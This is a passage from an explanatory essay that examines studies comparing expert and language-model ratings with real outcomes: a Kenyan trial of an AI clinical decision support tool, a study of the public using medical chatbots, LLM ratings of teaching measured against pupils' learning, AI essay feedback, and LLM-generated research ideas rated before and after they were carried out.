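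The table implies that errors were very common. The tool prevented one treatment error in every 13.9 visits, or 7.2 per 100. If that is a 12.7% reduction, the physicians must have found treatment errors in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it.

The physicians did not agree closely about which visits contained errors (kappa was 0.23 for diagnosis and 0.22 for treatment). Random disagreement doesn't explain the improvement, since noise would tend to make it look smaller. But a shared preference among the physicians could explain some of it. By the end of the study, a typical note was about 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without, and a fuller note may look like better care.

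Automated graders found a larger benefit than the physicians did. GPT-4.1's ratings showed a 21.5% reduction in treatment errors, even though in the study it agreed with physicians more closely than they agreed with each other. Korom and colleagues suggest that the benefit may have looked larger because a language model had already checked the notes GPT-4.1 was grading.

Penda also phoned patients eight days after their visits. Of those who answered, 3.8% in the group with the tool and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.23). Only about 39% of patients had outcome data. Patients in the two groups were about equally likely to see a pharmacist, go to another clinic or make an unplanned return to Penda.

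One analysis linked the ratings to what individual patients did next. Among patients who, in a physician's judgment, had received inappropriate medicines, 7.9% sought care outside Penda, compared with 12.3% of those who had received only appropriate ones. Worse-rated care was therefore associated with what looks like a better outcome. Korom and colleagues think patients were content when they got the medicines they felt they needed, whether or not they needed them. If so, seeking care elsewhere is a poor measure of recovery, and a rating that fails to predict it may still be sound.

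### The randomised trial

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, published in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026, reports a trial that followed patients more closely. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult, and enrolled 9,691 of their patients at 16 clinics. They randomised officers instead of patients because an officer who learned something from the tool could also use it when treating patients without the tool. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice for the tool but had no part in the trial's design or analysis.

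Six Kenyan family physicians rated the notes from 2,000 visits. According to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, they did not know which officers had used the tool. They rated its users' notes higher on all three questions:

- whether the diagnosis was appropriate (odds ratio 1.74)
- whether the notes were comprehensive (1.68)
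- whether the treatment plan was appropriate (1.71).

The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, and an odds ratio is the odds in one group divided by the odds in another. If half of the diagnoses made without the tool were rated good, an odds ratio of 1.74 would mean that about 64% of those made with it were.

The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis or death. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). After adjustment for clinic and officer, the odds ratio was 0.77 (95% interval 0.55 to 1.08).

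### Why the crude and adjusted figures disagree

There were more treatment failures with the tool than without it, with a crude odds ratio of 1.08. The 23% decrease in failures that Michigan Public reports is a decrease in the adjusted odds, and it was not statistically significant.

Adjustment can reverse a comparison if the two groups of patients came from different places. Suppose there are only two clinics, and patients at clinic A are sicker:

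| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 40 of 1,000 fail (4.0%) | 90 of 3,000 fail (3.0%) |
| Clinic B | 30 of 3,000 fail (1.0%) | 8 of 1,000 fail (0.8%) |
| Both | 70 of 4,000 fail (1.75%) | 98 of 4,000 fail (2.45%) |

The tool lowers the failure rate at both clinics, but the total makes it look harmful because most of its patients were at clinic A. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox.

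The trial's clinics were unbalanced in the same way. The Zimmerman clinic had 1,088 patients with the tool and 401 without, while the Pipeline clinic had 90 and 585. If patients at Zimmerman tended to do worse for other reasons, such as more serious illness, the crude comparison would make the tool look worse than it was. The adjusted analysis also accounts for differences between officers, so a few officers with many failures affect it less than they affect a simple total. The uneven clinics are the more likely explanation for the reversal, but confirming this would require the failure rate at each clinic.

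Agweyu and colleagues report that the estimates favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds because their model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall result. The adjusted figure is still better than the unadjusted one, because the imbalance between clinics is real and the adjusted analysis was the trial's main analysis. But the direction of the effect depends on the adjustment, so it would be unwise to treat the 23% reduction as established.

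### Did the experts rate the record or the care?

Better notes might not mean better care. AI Consult lets officers copy its suggestions into the record, so GPT-4o may have written some of the sentences that impressed the experts. The experts could also only judge a diagnosis by what the officer had written down. If Njeri had not listened to the boy's heart, her notes would have described a feverish baby with a stuffy nose, and a cold would have looked like a reasonable diagnosis to anyone who overlooked the heart rate.

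However, officers also order treatment through the record system, so a better treatment plan in the record should often mean different treatment for the patient. After adjustment, spending on antibiotics was about 15 cents per patient lower with the tool, which suggests that some prescriptions changed.

The trial found no clear improvement on its narrower measures of care. Among patients with a fever, 42% received correct antibiotic treatment with the tool (including no antibiotic when they didn't need one), compared with 46% without it. Officers with the tool newly diagnosed high blood pressure in 4.7% of the adults they assessed, compared with 5.5% for officers without it. Neither difference was statistically significant, and the fever comparison included only 315 patients.

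*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation more directly by giving health workers at two outpatient clinics in Nigeria feedback from a language model. The workers changed their prescriptions for more than half of the patients. Academic physicians who later read some of the notes, without knowing which plans the model had influenced, preferred the assisted ones. But the study's physicians at the clinics saw little or no improvement in diagnosis or treatment. The feedback reduced unnecessary malaria tests but led to more negative tests for urinary infections and anaemia, with no significant increase in cases found.

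This working paper has not been peer reviewed, and it can't show what happened at Penda. But it makes the explanation credible, because people reading the notes and people at the clinic judged the same kind of assistance differently.

### Unheeded alerts and passing illnesses

The trial's experts also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. They judged 91.8% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4.2% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts thought the officers' decisions about whether to follow the advice were justified only 28.4% of the time.

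Officers might have helped more patients by following more of the advice. The tool's measured effect on treatment errors grew after Penda's coaching began in 2025, which supports this, and the trial offered no extra incentives to use the tool. But ignored alerts cannot explain why better-rated notes did not lead to clearly better outcomes, because the experts rated the final notes, which already reflected whether officers had accepted or rejected the advice. The ratings would miss ignored advice only if an officer corrected the record to clear an alert but treated the patient in the same way.

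A more convincing explanation is that most primary care patients get better whatever the clinician does, as Alastair Denniston, one of the trial's researchers, says in the University of Birmingham announcement. In the 2025 figures, physicians found treatment errors in about 57% of visits without the tool, but only 4.3% of the patients from those visits who answered the telephone said they were not better. A child with a viral cold who gets a useless antibiotic has been treated badly but will probably be well within a week. The harm may also come after day 14, or to someone else, as with antibiotic resistance. Even Njeri's patient might not have counted as a treatment failure if she had sent him home, because a heart defect can take longer than two weeks to cause obvious trouble.

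We can use the 2025 ratings to estimate how much the tool might reduce treatment failures. Suppose every failure resulted from a treatment error, and the tool prevented 12.7% of treatment errors regardless of how dangerous they were. The failure rate would then fall by 12.7%, from 2.0% to about 1.75%. The real effect would be smaller if some failures had other causes, or larger if the tool was especially good at catching dangerous errors.

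### How many patients a rare outcome requires

The researchers designed the trial to detect a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1%, which is far more than the ratings gave reason to expect. For a comparison of two proportions, the number of patients needed in each arm is approximately:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the failure rates without and with the tool. The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², which gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. For a fall from 2.0% to 1.5%:

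n = 7.85 × (0.0196 + 0.0148) / 0.005² ≈ 10,800

The difference is squared in the denominator, so halving it roughly quadruples the number of patients. The trial also needed extra patients because those who see the same officer tend to have similar outcomes, and each one therefore adds less information. Agweyu and colleagues planned for this by multiplying the sample by 1.5:

| Failure rate falls from 2.0% to | Patients per arm | Both arms, allowing for clustering |
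|---|---|---|
| 1.0% | 2,300 | 6,900 |
| 1.5% | 10,800 | 32,400 |
| 1.75% | 46,200 | 138,600 |

The trial analysed 9,347 patients, which gave it only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a fall to 1.5%, with the same allowance for clustering. Bilal Mateen, a co-author, told Michigan Public that about 139,000 people would be needed to detect a meaningful difference. That matches the last row, although the article doesn't give the size of the difference he meant.

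The abstract's claim that the tool "did not reduce" treatment failure is stronger than the data allow. The adjusted central estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, but the results are compatible with anything from 13 fewer to one more. If the central estimate were correct, the tool would prevent about 2,000 failures a year across Penda's 400,000 annual visits. At four cents a patient, the model would cost about $8 for each failure avoided, not counting staff time or software. A benefit of that size would be worthwhile, but the trial neither demonstrates it nor rules it out.

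Agweyu and colleagues call the tool safe in their abstract, but they acknowledge later in the paper that the trial was too small to detect rare serious harms.

### Experts also judged the outcome

The outcome depended partly on expert opinion. The six physicians who rated the notes also decided which patients counted as treatment failures. Two of them reviewed each reported event without knowing which group the patient was in or what AI Consult had advised, and a third settled any disagreement they couldn't resolve. Some failures, such as a hospital admission, needed little interpretation, but a missed diagnosis or an inappropriate prescription required the same kind of judgment as the ratings.

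The two measures could therefore share errors. If the physicians disliked a drug, they might mark down a treatment plan that included it and also be more likely to judge the prescription a failure. A tool that steered officers away from that drug would then improve the results on both measures without making anyone healthier. The trial's outcome showed no clear improvement even with this possible bias in the tool's favour. Deaths and hospital admissions are harder to dispute, but only 14 patients with the tool and 17 without it had either.

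The trial compares two groups, so it doesn't show whether patients with the best-rated notes did better than those with the worst. Agweyu and colleagues plan to release the ratings and outcomes for the 2,000 reviewed visits, which would allow a direct test of whether the ratings predict outcomes. But if about 2% of those patients had treatment failures, the test would depend on roughly 40 patients.

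### Members of the public using chatbots

At Penda, a trained officer examined the patient and decided what to do with the model's advice. People who consult a chatbot at home must decide for themselves which symptoms to mention and which advice to follow.

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, February 2026) tested how well people assess medical problems with a language model's help. The Oxford-led team collected the data in 2024. They gave 1,298 adults in the UK written descriptions of medical problems, from a common cold to bleeding around the brain, and asked them to imagine having the problem at home. Participants had to name the conditions they considered relevant and choose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control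 group used whatever they normally would, mostly search engines and trusted websites. Doctors had written the cases and set the correct answers.

When the researchers gave the full descriptions directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people using the models.

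In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, partly because users left out important details. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with incomplete information, and users supplied more symptoms later in only seven of those. Many users also failed to use a correct suggestion when they got one. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct, and users' final lists were only slightly more accurate, at 38.7%.

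Two people told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, which in this case were signs of bleeding around the brain. GPT-4o told the first to lie down in a dark room and the second to seek emergency care. Only the second person had said that the headache came on suddenly, although Bean and colleagues present the two replies as an example of inconsistency. A doctor would have asked the first person whether the headache was sudden. An expert who rated the first reply without seeing the full case might mark it down for failing to ask, but could not know that the answer would have changed the advice.

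The gap was smaller for choosing what to do next, which probably matters more to a patient than the name of the condition. The models alone chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People chose it about 43% of the time, with no significant difference between those who used a chatbot and those who didn't. The participants were not ill, and someone with a real headache might describe it more carefully or be too frightened to describe it well.

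Tests without real users did not predict these results. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on relevant medical exam questions while fewer than 20% of the people using it answered correctly. Bean and colleagues then replaced the participants with language models playing patients. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, but their performance on a given case was unrelated to that of real people. This is a reason to be cautious about tests such as VERA-MH, which also rely on simulated users.

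Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with newer models and human participants. A newer model might ask when a headache began without being prompted, but people would still have to choose among its suggestions. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) argues that most tests leave out taking the patient's history. It cites a 1975 study in which doctors' diagnoses, based only on the referral letter and the patient's history, matched the final diagnosis for 66 of 80 patients. Its own tests check whether models chosen to approximate ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude ask key questions before giving advice and correct a patient's unsafe plans. These tests are useful, but they measure what the model does, and a patient can still ignore a good question or follow an unsafe plan after being corrected.

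## Ratings of teaching that match experts but not pupils' learning

Treatment failures in the Kenyan trial were too rare to reveal a small benefit. Schools, by contrast, have an outcome for nearly every pupil, because most pupils take a mathematics test each year. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (Hardy and Kim, 2026) used American test results to check whether language models' ratings of teaching identify the teachers whose pupils learned more.

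The data come from the National Center for Teacher Effectiveness, a research project that filmed mathematics lessons for fourth and fifth graders (ages nine to eleven) in four US school districts. Trained observers rated short segments of each lesson. Sixty-three of them scored each aspect of a lesson from 1 to 3, using an instrument called Mathematical Quality of Instruction. Another 19 used CLASS, a general measure of teaching with scores from 1 to 7. The first group had to pass a certification exam, and both groups met regularly to calibrate their scores.

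Hardy and Kim gave transcripts of the lessons to 16 language models and asked them to rate seven aspects of teaching from the same two instruments:

- the teacher's explanations
- remediation, or how well the teacher gets at the cause of pupils' errors
- pupils' own questions and reasoning
- precision of mathematical language
- behaviour management
- instructional dialogue, or discussion that builds understanding
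- positive climate, or the warmth and respect in the classroom.

They tried three prompts with each model: a basic one, one with more detail from the rubric, and one that asked for step-by-step reasoning.

### Estimating what pupils gained

A value-added score estimates how much a teacher contributed to pupils' test results in one school year. Statisticians predict each pupil's score from earlier results, background and classmates. If similar pupils usually score 60 and Maya scores 64, she is 4 points above her prediction. The teacher's value-added score is roughly the average of these differences across the class. Raw test scores would favour teachers whose pupils were already doing well.

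Value-added scores are noisy. In a class of 25, a few pupils who are ill or lucky on test day can shift the average. Hardy and Kim write that the scores are about as accurate as predictions of a baseball pitcher's record from one year to the next. Judging a teacher from one segment of a lesson is harder still, like predicting the pitcher's record from a few innings. To reduce the noise, Hardy and Kim combined value-added scores from the state exam and a low-stakes test that the research project gave.

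### Comparing two rankings

Hardy and Kim compared rankings instead of scores, because one rater's 2 may mean the same as another's 3. They used Kendall's tau, which counts how often two measures put the same lesson higher:

τ = (agreeing pairs − disagreeing pairs) / √(pairs untied on the first measure × pairs untied on the second)

Tau is 1 when the two rankings are identical, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and 0 when they agree on as many pairs as they disagree on.

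Suppose an automated grader and an expert each rate four lessons, A to D, by different teachers. Four lessons make six pairs:

| Pair | Higher score from the grader | Higher score from the expert | Larger pupil gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A | B | B |
| A and C | A | A | C |
| A and D | A | A | D |
| B and C | B | B | B |
| B and D | B | B | B |
| C and D | C | D | D |

The grader and the expert agree on four pairs and disagree on two, so tau is (4 − 2)/6, or 0.33. The expert's ratings also have a tau of 0.33 with pupils' gains. But the grader's ratings match the gains on only two pairs, so the tau between them is −0.33. A school that used this grader to find its best teacher would choose A, whose pupils gained the least.

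### What the models' ratings tracked

The main comparison with learning covered four aspects of teaching: behaviour management, instructional dialogue, precision of language and remediation. The observers' ratings correlated weakly and positively with value-added scores, with taus from 0.03 to 0.14. The models' ratings often correlated negatively with those scores. On remediation, the median tau for individual models was about −0.15. Correcting for noise in the value-added scores made each of these taus larger in size but couldn't change its sign.

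Models whose ratings were closer to the observers' did not match pupils' learning any better, and in many cases their ratings were more negatively related to it. Models designed to reason at length before answering did no better at matching either the observers or learning. Some smaller or older models matched the observers less closely but learning slightly more closely. After examining these cases, Hardy and Kim suspect that the models were responding to superficial features of the transcripts that happened to go with higher gains, rather than applying the rubric.

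They also ran a stricter analysis that first removed differences in value-added scores linked to things such as district, class size and pupils' earlier results. The average tau across models was negative for all seven aspects:

| Aspect of teaching | Average tau with value-added | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour management | −0.36 | −0.43 to −0.29 |
| Remediation | −0.23 | −0.28 to −0.18 |
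| Explanations | −0.21 | −0.26 to −0.16 |
| Precision of language | −0.18 | −0.23 to −0.13 |
| Positive climate | −0.14 | −0.21 to −0.07 |
| Instructional dialogue | −0.14 | −0.21 to −0.07 |
| Pupils' questions and reasoning | −0.12 | −0.17 to −0.07 |

If no scores were tied, a tau of −0.36 would mean that the higher-rated lesson belonged to the teacher with the lower value-added score in 68% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

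The models' ratings correlated much more closely with one another than with the observers' ratings. This is partly to be expected, because the models all read the same transcripts while the observers watched videos, and noise in the observers' ratings lowers their correlation with anything. It is more telling that each model's scores for different aspects of teaching tended to rise and fall together, more than the observers' scores did. Each model's seven scores may all have reflected one general impression of good teaching, much as the three psychiatrists seem to have relied on an overall impression of risk.

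### Combining models made it worse

Since averaging usually makes ratings more reliable, Hardy and Kim tried two ways of combining models. They averaged the models' scores, giving more weight to models that did well on a test of teaching knowledge, and the median tau between remediation ratings and pupils' learning fell from about −0.15 to −0.28. They also tried keeping only the lessons on which three models gave identical ratings, and tau for behaviour management fell below −0.2.

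Less noise would make any correlation look stronger, whether positive or negative, but this probably doesn't explain the whole drop on remediation. If a single model's scores had a reliability of 0.50, averaging any number of similar models could take a correlation of −0.15 only to about −0.21. Models whose ratings correlated more negatively with learning may therefore have been given more weight. The result for unanimous ratings is harder to interpret, because lessons on which three models agree may differ from other lessons.

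In both cases, agreement between models did not indicate that they were right, so a panel of models would be a poor safeguard against mistakes like these.

### Would another model or prompt help?

Hardy and Kim also tried to find out where the errors came from. They put the models' ratings and the value-added scores on a common scale and squared the difference to get an error for each combination of model, prompt, task (here, one aspect of teaching) and transcript. They then divided the variation in these errors among those four sources and their combinations.

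If model X has larger errors than model Y on every lesson, the difference counts towards the share for the model alone, and switching to Y would help. If X does worse on noisy lessons and Y does worse on quiet ones, the difference counts towards the share for the combination of model and transcript, and neither model is a better choice overall.

| Source of variation in the errors | Median share |
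|---|---|
| Model alone | 7% |
| Prompt alone | 2% |
| Model and prompt together | 2% |
| Task, transcript, and the two together | 14% |
| Model, task and transcript together | 19% |
| Model, prompt and transcript together | 14% |
| All four together, plus random error | 24% |
| Other combinations | 9% |

The shares are medians of separate estimates, so they don't add up to exactly 100%. Hardy and Kim conclude that the choice of model or prompt reliably accounts for only 15% of the error. A developer who tries several models may find one that does better on a few transcripts, but shouldn't expect the same improvement on new transcripts.

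This doesn't mean that the models mostly made the same errors. In the table, only 14% of the variation comes from sources that involve neither the model nor the prompt. Most of the rest depends on the model, but in ways that vary by transcript. The models look more alike in a second analysis, which covered all seven tasks and recorded whether each rating was too high or too low, because the model and prompt could account for at most 56.4% of the variation there. Part of the remainder may only reflect tasks on which every model gives high scores, which would not affect how the models rank lessons.

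The small share for prompts is also very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0% to 58%. Hardy and Kim tested only three prompts, which is too few to estimate how much prompts vary. This is a simpler explanation for the wide interval than theirs, which is that some prompts occasionally cause large errors. The analysis also compares only existing models. If all 16 are about equally bad at recognising effective teaching, choosing between them will matter little, but a model trained differently might still do much better.

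### Is the test of learning to blame?

Value-added scores are a noisy standard for judging ratings, and they describe a teacher's whole year, while each rating covers only a few minutes of one lesson. But random noise pulls correlations towards zero, so it can't explain why the average tau was negative on all seven aspects. The observers, who rated the same lessons, had a weak positive relation with the same scores. Hardy and Kim tested whether this relation was real with seven checks on each of the four aspects in the main comparison. Three aspects passed all seven checks, and remediation passed five.

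The size of the negative relation is also surprising, because ratings of a short transcript reached −0.36 when those of trained observers reach only 0.14 at best. One untested explanation is that the models were responding to some lasting feature of the classroom that goes with lower gains. For example, a teacher who often praises and corrects pupils aloud leaves plenty of evidence of behaviour management in a transcript, but may be doing so because the class is disruptive. The transcript would show no such evidence when a teacher quiets a class with a look.

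The models were also at a real disadvantage because they could not see the classroom. Comparing them with observers is therefore a fair test of how well they rate lessons from transcripts, which is how researchers have mostly tried to automate the task, but not of whether they understand teaching.

The stricter analysis removed, among other differences, those linked to teachers' knowledge of mathematics and of pupils' common misconceptions. If teachers who know more also teach better, it removed some of the teaching quality that a rater should notice. The main comparison doesn't have this problem, and negative values appeared there too.

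The evidence also comes from a single dataset. Hardy and Kim know of only one other that links lessons to both expert ratings and value-added scores, and it is not public. The 16 models produced most of the 103,148 ratings, but they all rated the same lessons, taught by at most a few hundred teachers, so an unusual feature of those classrooms would affect every model's ratings. Hardy and Kim acknowledge that earlier researchers may have introduced a bias when they chose the test lessons. Those researchers favoured passages with few inaudible words, which may have come from quieter classes.

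Finally, test scores measure only part of what schools are meant to achieve. A warm classroom might make children happier or keep them in school longer without raising their mathematics results that year. A negative relation with value-added scores is therefore less worrying for ratings of positive climate than for ratings of remediation, because remediation is supposed to help pupils understand the mathematics.

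The study's best-supported conclusion is that agreement with the observers did not show whether a model's ratings tracked learning. The observers' ratings were so weakly related to learning that it was mathematically possible for a model's ratings to match them closely and still correlate negatively with learning. The study also supports well the finding that models can agree with one another and still be wrong. It is much less certain that language models would give higher ratings to less effective teachers in other schools or subjects. Hardy and Kim suggest that the models learned the same mistaken idea of good teaching from similar internet text, which is plausible but untested.

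### How noisy ratings flatter a grader

Unreliable expert ratings are part of the problem, because they can make a grader look better than it is. Hardy showed this in *All that Glitters* using the same lessons, comparing ChatGPT with five small models that he had trained on the observers' ratings. The first three columns of figures below show the rank correlation with a randomly chosen observer. The last two show generalizability, which here means the share of variation in ratings that reflects lasting differences between teachers, after setting aside differences in raters' strictness.

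| Aspect of teaching | Another observer | Trained models | ChatGPT | Generalizability, observers | Generalizability, trained models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations | 0.27 | 0.46 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| Precision of language | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| Remediation | 0.32 | 0.46 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Pupils' questions and reasoning | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.09 |

On all four aspects, the trained models agreed with an observer more closely than a second observer did, which makes them better than human by the usual standard. But a model trained on many observers' ratings tends to predict something like their average, so it can agree more closely than a second observer without analysing the lesson any better.

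The trained models' ratings of explanations had a correlation of 0.46 with observers' ratings, but they showed no lasting differences between teachers. The observers' ratings did show some. Without that contrast, the models' result would not be alarming, because a teacher may explain things well in one lesson and badly in the next. Hardy points out that the transcripts given to the models did not mark who was speaking, so it would have been hard for the models to distinguish a teacher's explanation from a pupil's. He suggests that they had picked up ways of speaking that are common among stronger teachers. If so, the high correlation was misleading, and a teacher could not have relied on the score for advice on explaining fractions.

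Between 85% and 91% of the variation in the human observers' ratings came from something other than lasting differences between teachers, such as the particular lesson, the segment or the observer. American schools use ratings of this kind in decisions about teachers' careers. Hardy estimates that the human ratings would get worse if schools combined them with ChatGPT's.

### Learning from the observers

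Transcripts do seem to contain some information about how much pupils learn. In *Measuring Teaching with LLMs*, Hardy (2025) trained a new set of small models on the observers' ratings of 25 aspects of teaching. The best models' scores correlated above 0.65 with expert ratings on CLASS. He also compared the models' scores with value-added scores at several points during training. As the models came to agree more closely with the observers, their 25 scores taken together generally became more closely related to learning.

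This result is more encouraging than the one for the general-purpose models, but the two are not directly comparable. Hardy used canonical correlation, which finds the combination of ratings most closely related to the outcome. With 25 ratings to combine, this method will nearly always find some positive relation in the data it is fitted to, even by chance. The improvement during training is therefore better evidence than the size of the relation at any one point. A school without value-added scores would also not know how to combine the 25 ratings.

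For single aspects of teaching, a model's scores sometimes became more closely related to pupils' learning early in training and then less so, even as they continued to match the observers' ratings better. Hardy suggests that the models first learned what good teaching generally looks like, and later began to fit noise in the observers' ratings or fine distinctions that matter to observers but not to pupils. He did not test this directly.

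If he is right, the best time to stop training is before agreement with experts peaks, just as the medical models did best before training had fully optimized them for their grader's scores. But a developer with only expert ratings would see agreement still rising and keep training. To find the right time to stop, the developer would need to measure pupils' learning, even if only in a small sample of classes.

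### Teachers' ratings and students' reactions

*How Well Does AI-Generated Feedback Work?* (Coyne, Galvan-Sosa and colleagues, 2026) studied a university English course in which GPT-4o commented on language errors in students' essays. Students could click to like or dislike each comment. Four teachers with at least nine years' experience rated a sample of the comments, including 295 that students had viewed or reacted to.

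On average, the teachers gave 4.12 out of 5 to comments that students liked, 3.83 to those they disliked, and 4.04 to those they viewed without reacting. The differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.0625), and none of the teachers' yes-or-no criteria, such as whether a comment was factually correct, was significantly related to students' reactions.

Coyne and colleagues infer that teachers and students were judging fundamentally different things, which is possible, but the data are too limited to show it. Students reacted to only about 3% of the comments they viewed, and over 92% of their reactions were likes, which leaves about 45 dislikes in the whole course. The teachers also agreed only moderately with one another on overall quality (alpha 0.45). The study could easily have missed a real relation between teachers' ratings and students' reactions, and the averages were in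 the expected direction. The study also cannot show whose judgment was better, because it did not measure whether the students' English improved. Students may like a comment because it is easy to follow, even if a harder one would teach them more.

About half of the students never opened the feedback page, and students viewed only 13% of the nearly 145,000 comments that the system wrote. This simpler finding may matter more for learning, because the teachers' high ratings reflect only what a comment could do for a student who reads it.

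## Research ideas rated before and after they were carried out

A research proposal does little good until someone carries it out, but funders have to judge proposals in advance, and so do developers who want language models to do research. Chenglei Si and colleagues at Stanford had experts rate a set of research ideas and then paid other researchers to carry some of them out, so we can compare the ratings with the results.

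### Rating the proposals

In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024), 49 language-processing researchers each proposed a new way of prompting language models on one of seven topics, such as safety, factuality or mathematics. A program built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote an equal number of proposals on the same topics. It read related papers, generated 4,000 candidate ideas per topic, discarded near-duplicates and ranked the roughly 200 that remained. Another model rewrote every proposal in the same style to hide its source.

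Seventy-nine researchers then scored the proposals from 1 to 10. They gave the model's ideas 5.64 for novelty on average, compared with 4.84 for the human ideas, a difference that was significant in all three statistical tests. They also rated the model's ideas as more exciting (5.19 vs. 4.55) and slightly less feasible (6.34 vs. 6.61), but the evidence for these differences was weaker.

The human ideas may not have been strong competition. Most of the writers thought of their idea on the spot, and on average they ranked it in only about the top 43% of their past ideas.

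The reviewers agreed little about which ideas were good. When half of them picked the best and worst quarters of the ideas, the other half's scores matched that split 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Their overall scores correlated strongly with their ratings for excitement (0.854) but hardly at all with those for feasibility (0.097), so a proposal lost little for being hard to carry out.

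### The same ideas after 100 hours of work

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), 43 researchers chose topics they knew and each received a random idea on one of them, without learning whether a person or a model had written it. They spent an average of 103 hours writing code, running the experiments and describing the results in a short paper. Another 58 researchers reviewed the papers, also without knowing where the ideas came from.

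| Score out of 10 | Human ideas: before | After | Change | Model's ideas: before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | −0.01 | 5.78 | 4.73 | −1.05 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | +0.08 | 5.65 | 3.90 | −1.76 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | −0.05 | 6.00 | 4.13 | −1.88 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | −0.63 | 5.38 | 3.41 | −1.98 |

The model's ideas scored higher than the human ideas on all four measures before they were carried out, but lower on all four afterwards. Their scores also fell significantly more on every measure. The human ideas' final lead was significant for excitement, effectiveness and overall score when every review counted separately, but four or five reviews of one paper are not independent evidence about human ideas in general. When each idea counted once, the lead was not significant. The study therefore shows that the model's ideas lost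 their advantage, but only suggests that the human ideas were better.

Neither group did well. Both average effectiveness scores lie between 3 (mostly on par with existing methods) and 5 (mixed results).

Si and colleagues also tested whether the early ratings predicted the later ones, by correlating the ideas' scores before and after the work was done. For effectiveness, the correlation was 0.17 among the model's ideas and 0.02 among the human ones. For excitement, it was −0.32 among the model's ideas, so proposals rated more exciting tended to become papers rated less so. With only 24 ideas, the 95% interval for that correlation runs from about −0.64 to 0.10, and noisy reviews would weaken any real relation. Still, a funder who had picked the top-rated proposals would have had little reason to expect the best projects.

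### What reviewers learned from the results

Reviewers of the proposals often had to assume that a method would work. One wrote about an idea for reducing social bias, "This is pretty hard to predict." Once there were results, almost every reviewer took them into account, and problems with the experiments came up much more often:

- *Performance.* The model proposed "Empathetic Cascading Networks", which turned out to be not much better than a basic prompt asking for empathy.
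- *Cost.* A reviewer found "Adaptive Contextual Pruning", a method for making long answers more relevant, "very computationally expensive". The paper still averaged 5.0 overall, well above the average for either group.
- *Baselines.* The paper on "Contrastive Semantic Pivot Prompting" compared the method only with the simplest alternatives. The original proposal had also called for a dataset that does not exist.
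- *Evaluation.* The proposal for "Sociolinguistic Role-Play Prompting" promised ratings by native speakers, which one reviewer thought could be a major contribution. The researcher who carried it out used a language model as the grader instead, and a later reviewer complained that this made it hard to tell whether the method worked.

Reviewers could have anticipated some of these problems, because each proposal included a step-by-step plan for the experiments. A rubric with questions about cost and baselines might have lowered some of the early scores. But whatever the rubric, the reviewers could not have known how well an untested method would perform.

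### Other explanations for the drop

The researchers who carried out the ideas could change details of the experiments, though not the method itself. They made about three changes per idea for both human and model ideas, but changed how success was measured more often for the model's ideas. For six of the model's ideas, they replaced a planned human evaluation. Leaving out those six makes the drop in ratings slightly larger, so the substitution doesn't explain the result. Reviewers found the two groups of papers about equally faithful to the original proposals. Researchers spent an average of 19 hours longer on each human idea, which may have helped those ideas a little.

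Chance could explain part of the difference between the two groups' changes in score. The model's ideas in the second study had started with unusually high effectiveness scores, averaging 6.00, compared with 5.48 for all 49 of the model's ideas in the first study. The human ideas had started slightly low, at 4.83 compared with 5.10. Unusually high or low scores tend to move toward the average when other people rate the same thing, because some of them were due partly to chance. If the early ratings contained no information about differences between ideas within each group, the model's ideas would be expected to fall by about 0.5 and the human ideas to rise by about 0.3, which accounts for 0.8 of the 1.8-point difference between the two changes. The same calculation also explains less than half of the difference on each of the other measures.

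The ratings given after the ideas were carried out are still expert judgments. Reviewers can judge much of a method's effectiveness from a table of results, but how exciting they find it remains a matter of taste. However, shared taste can't easily explain why the model's lead disappeared, because if reviewers at both stages had the same taste, it would have tended to preserve that lead. A stricter test would be whether other researchers later used the methods successfully.

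The model dates from 2024, and every idea was about prompting, so the result may not apply to newer models or other kinds of research. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a system that carries out models' ideas automatically. They write that current models still often produce plausible but ineffective ideas. Models that could learn from the results found some useful methods, but their progress usually stalled early. This work had no human ideas or advance ratings for comparison, so it can't show whether the gap has narrowed.

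### What scientists like in an idea

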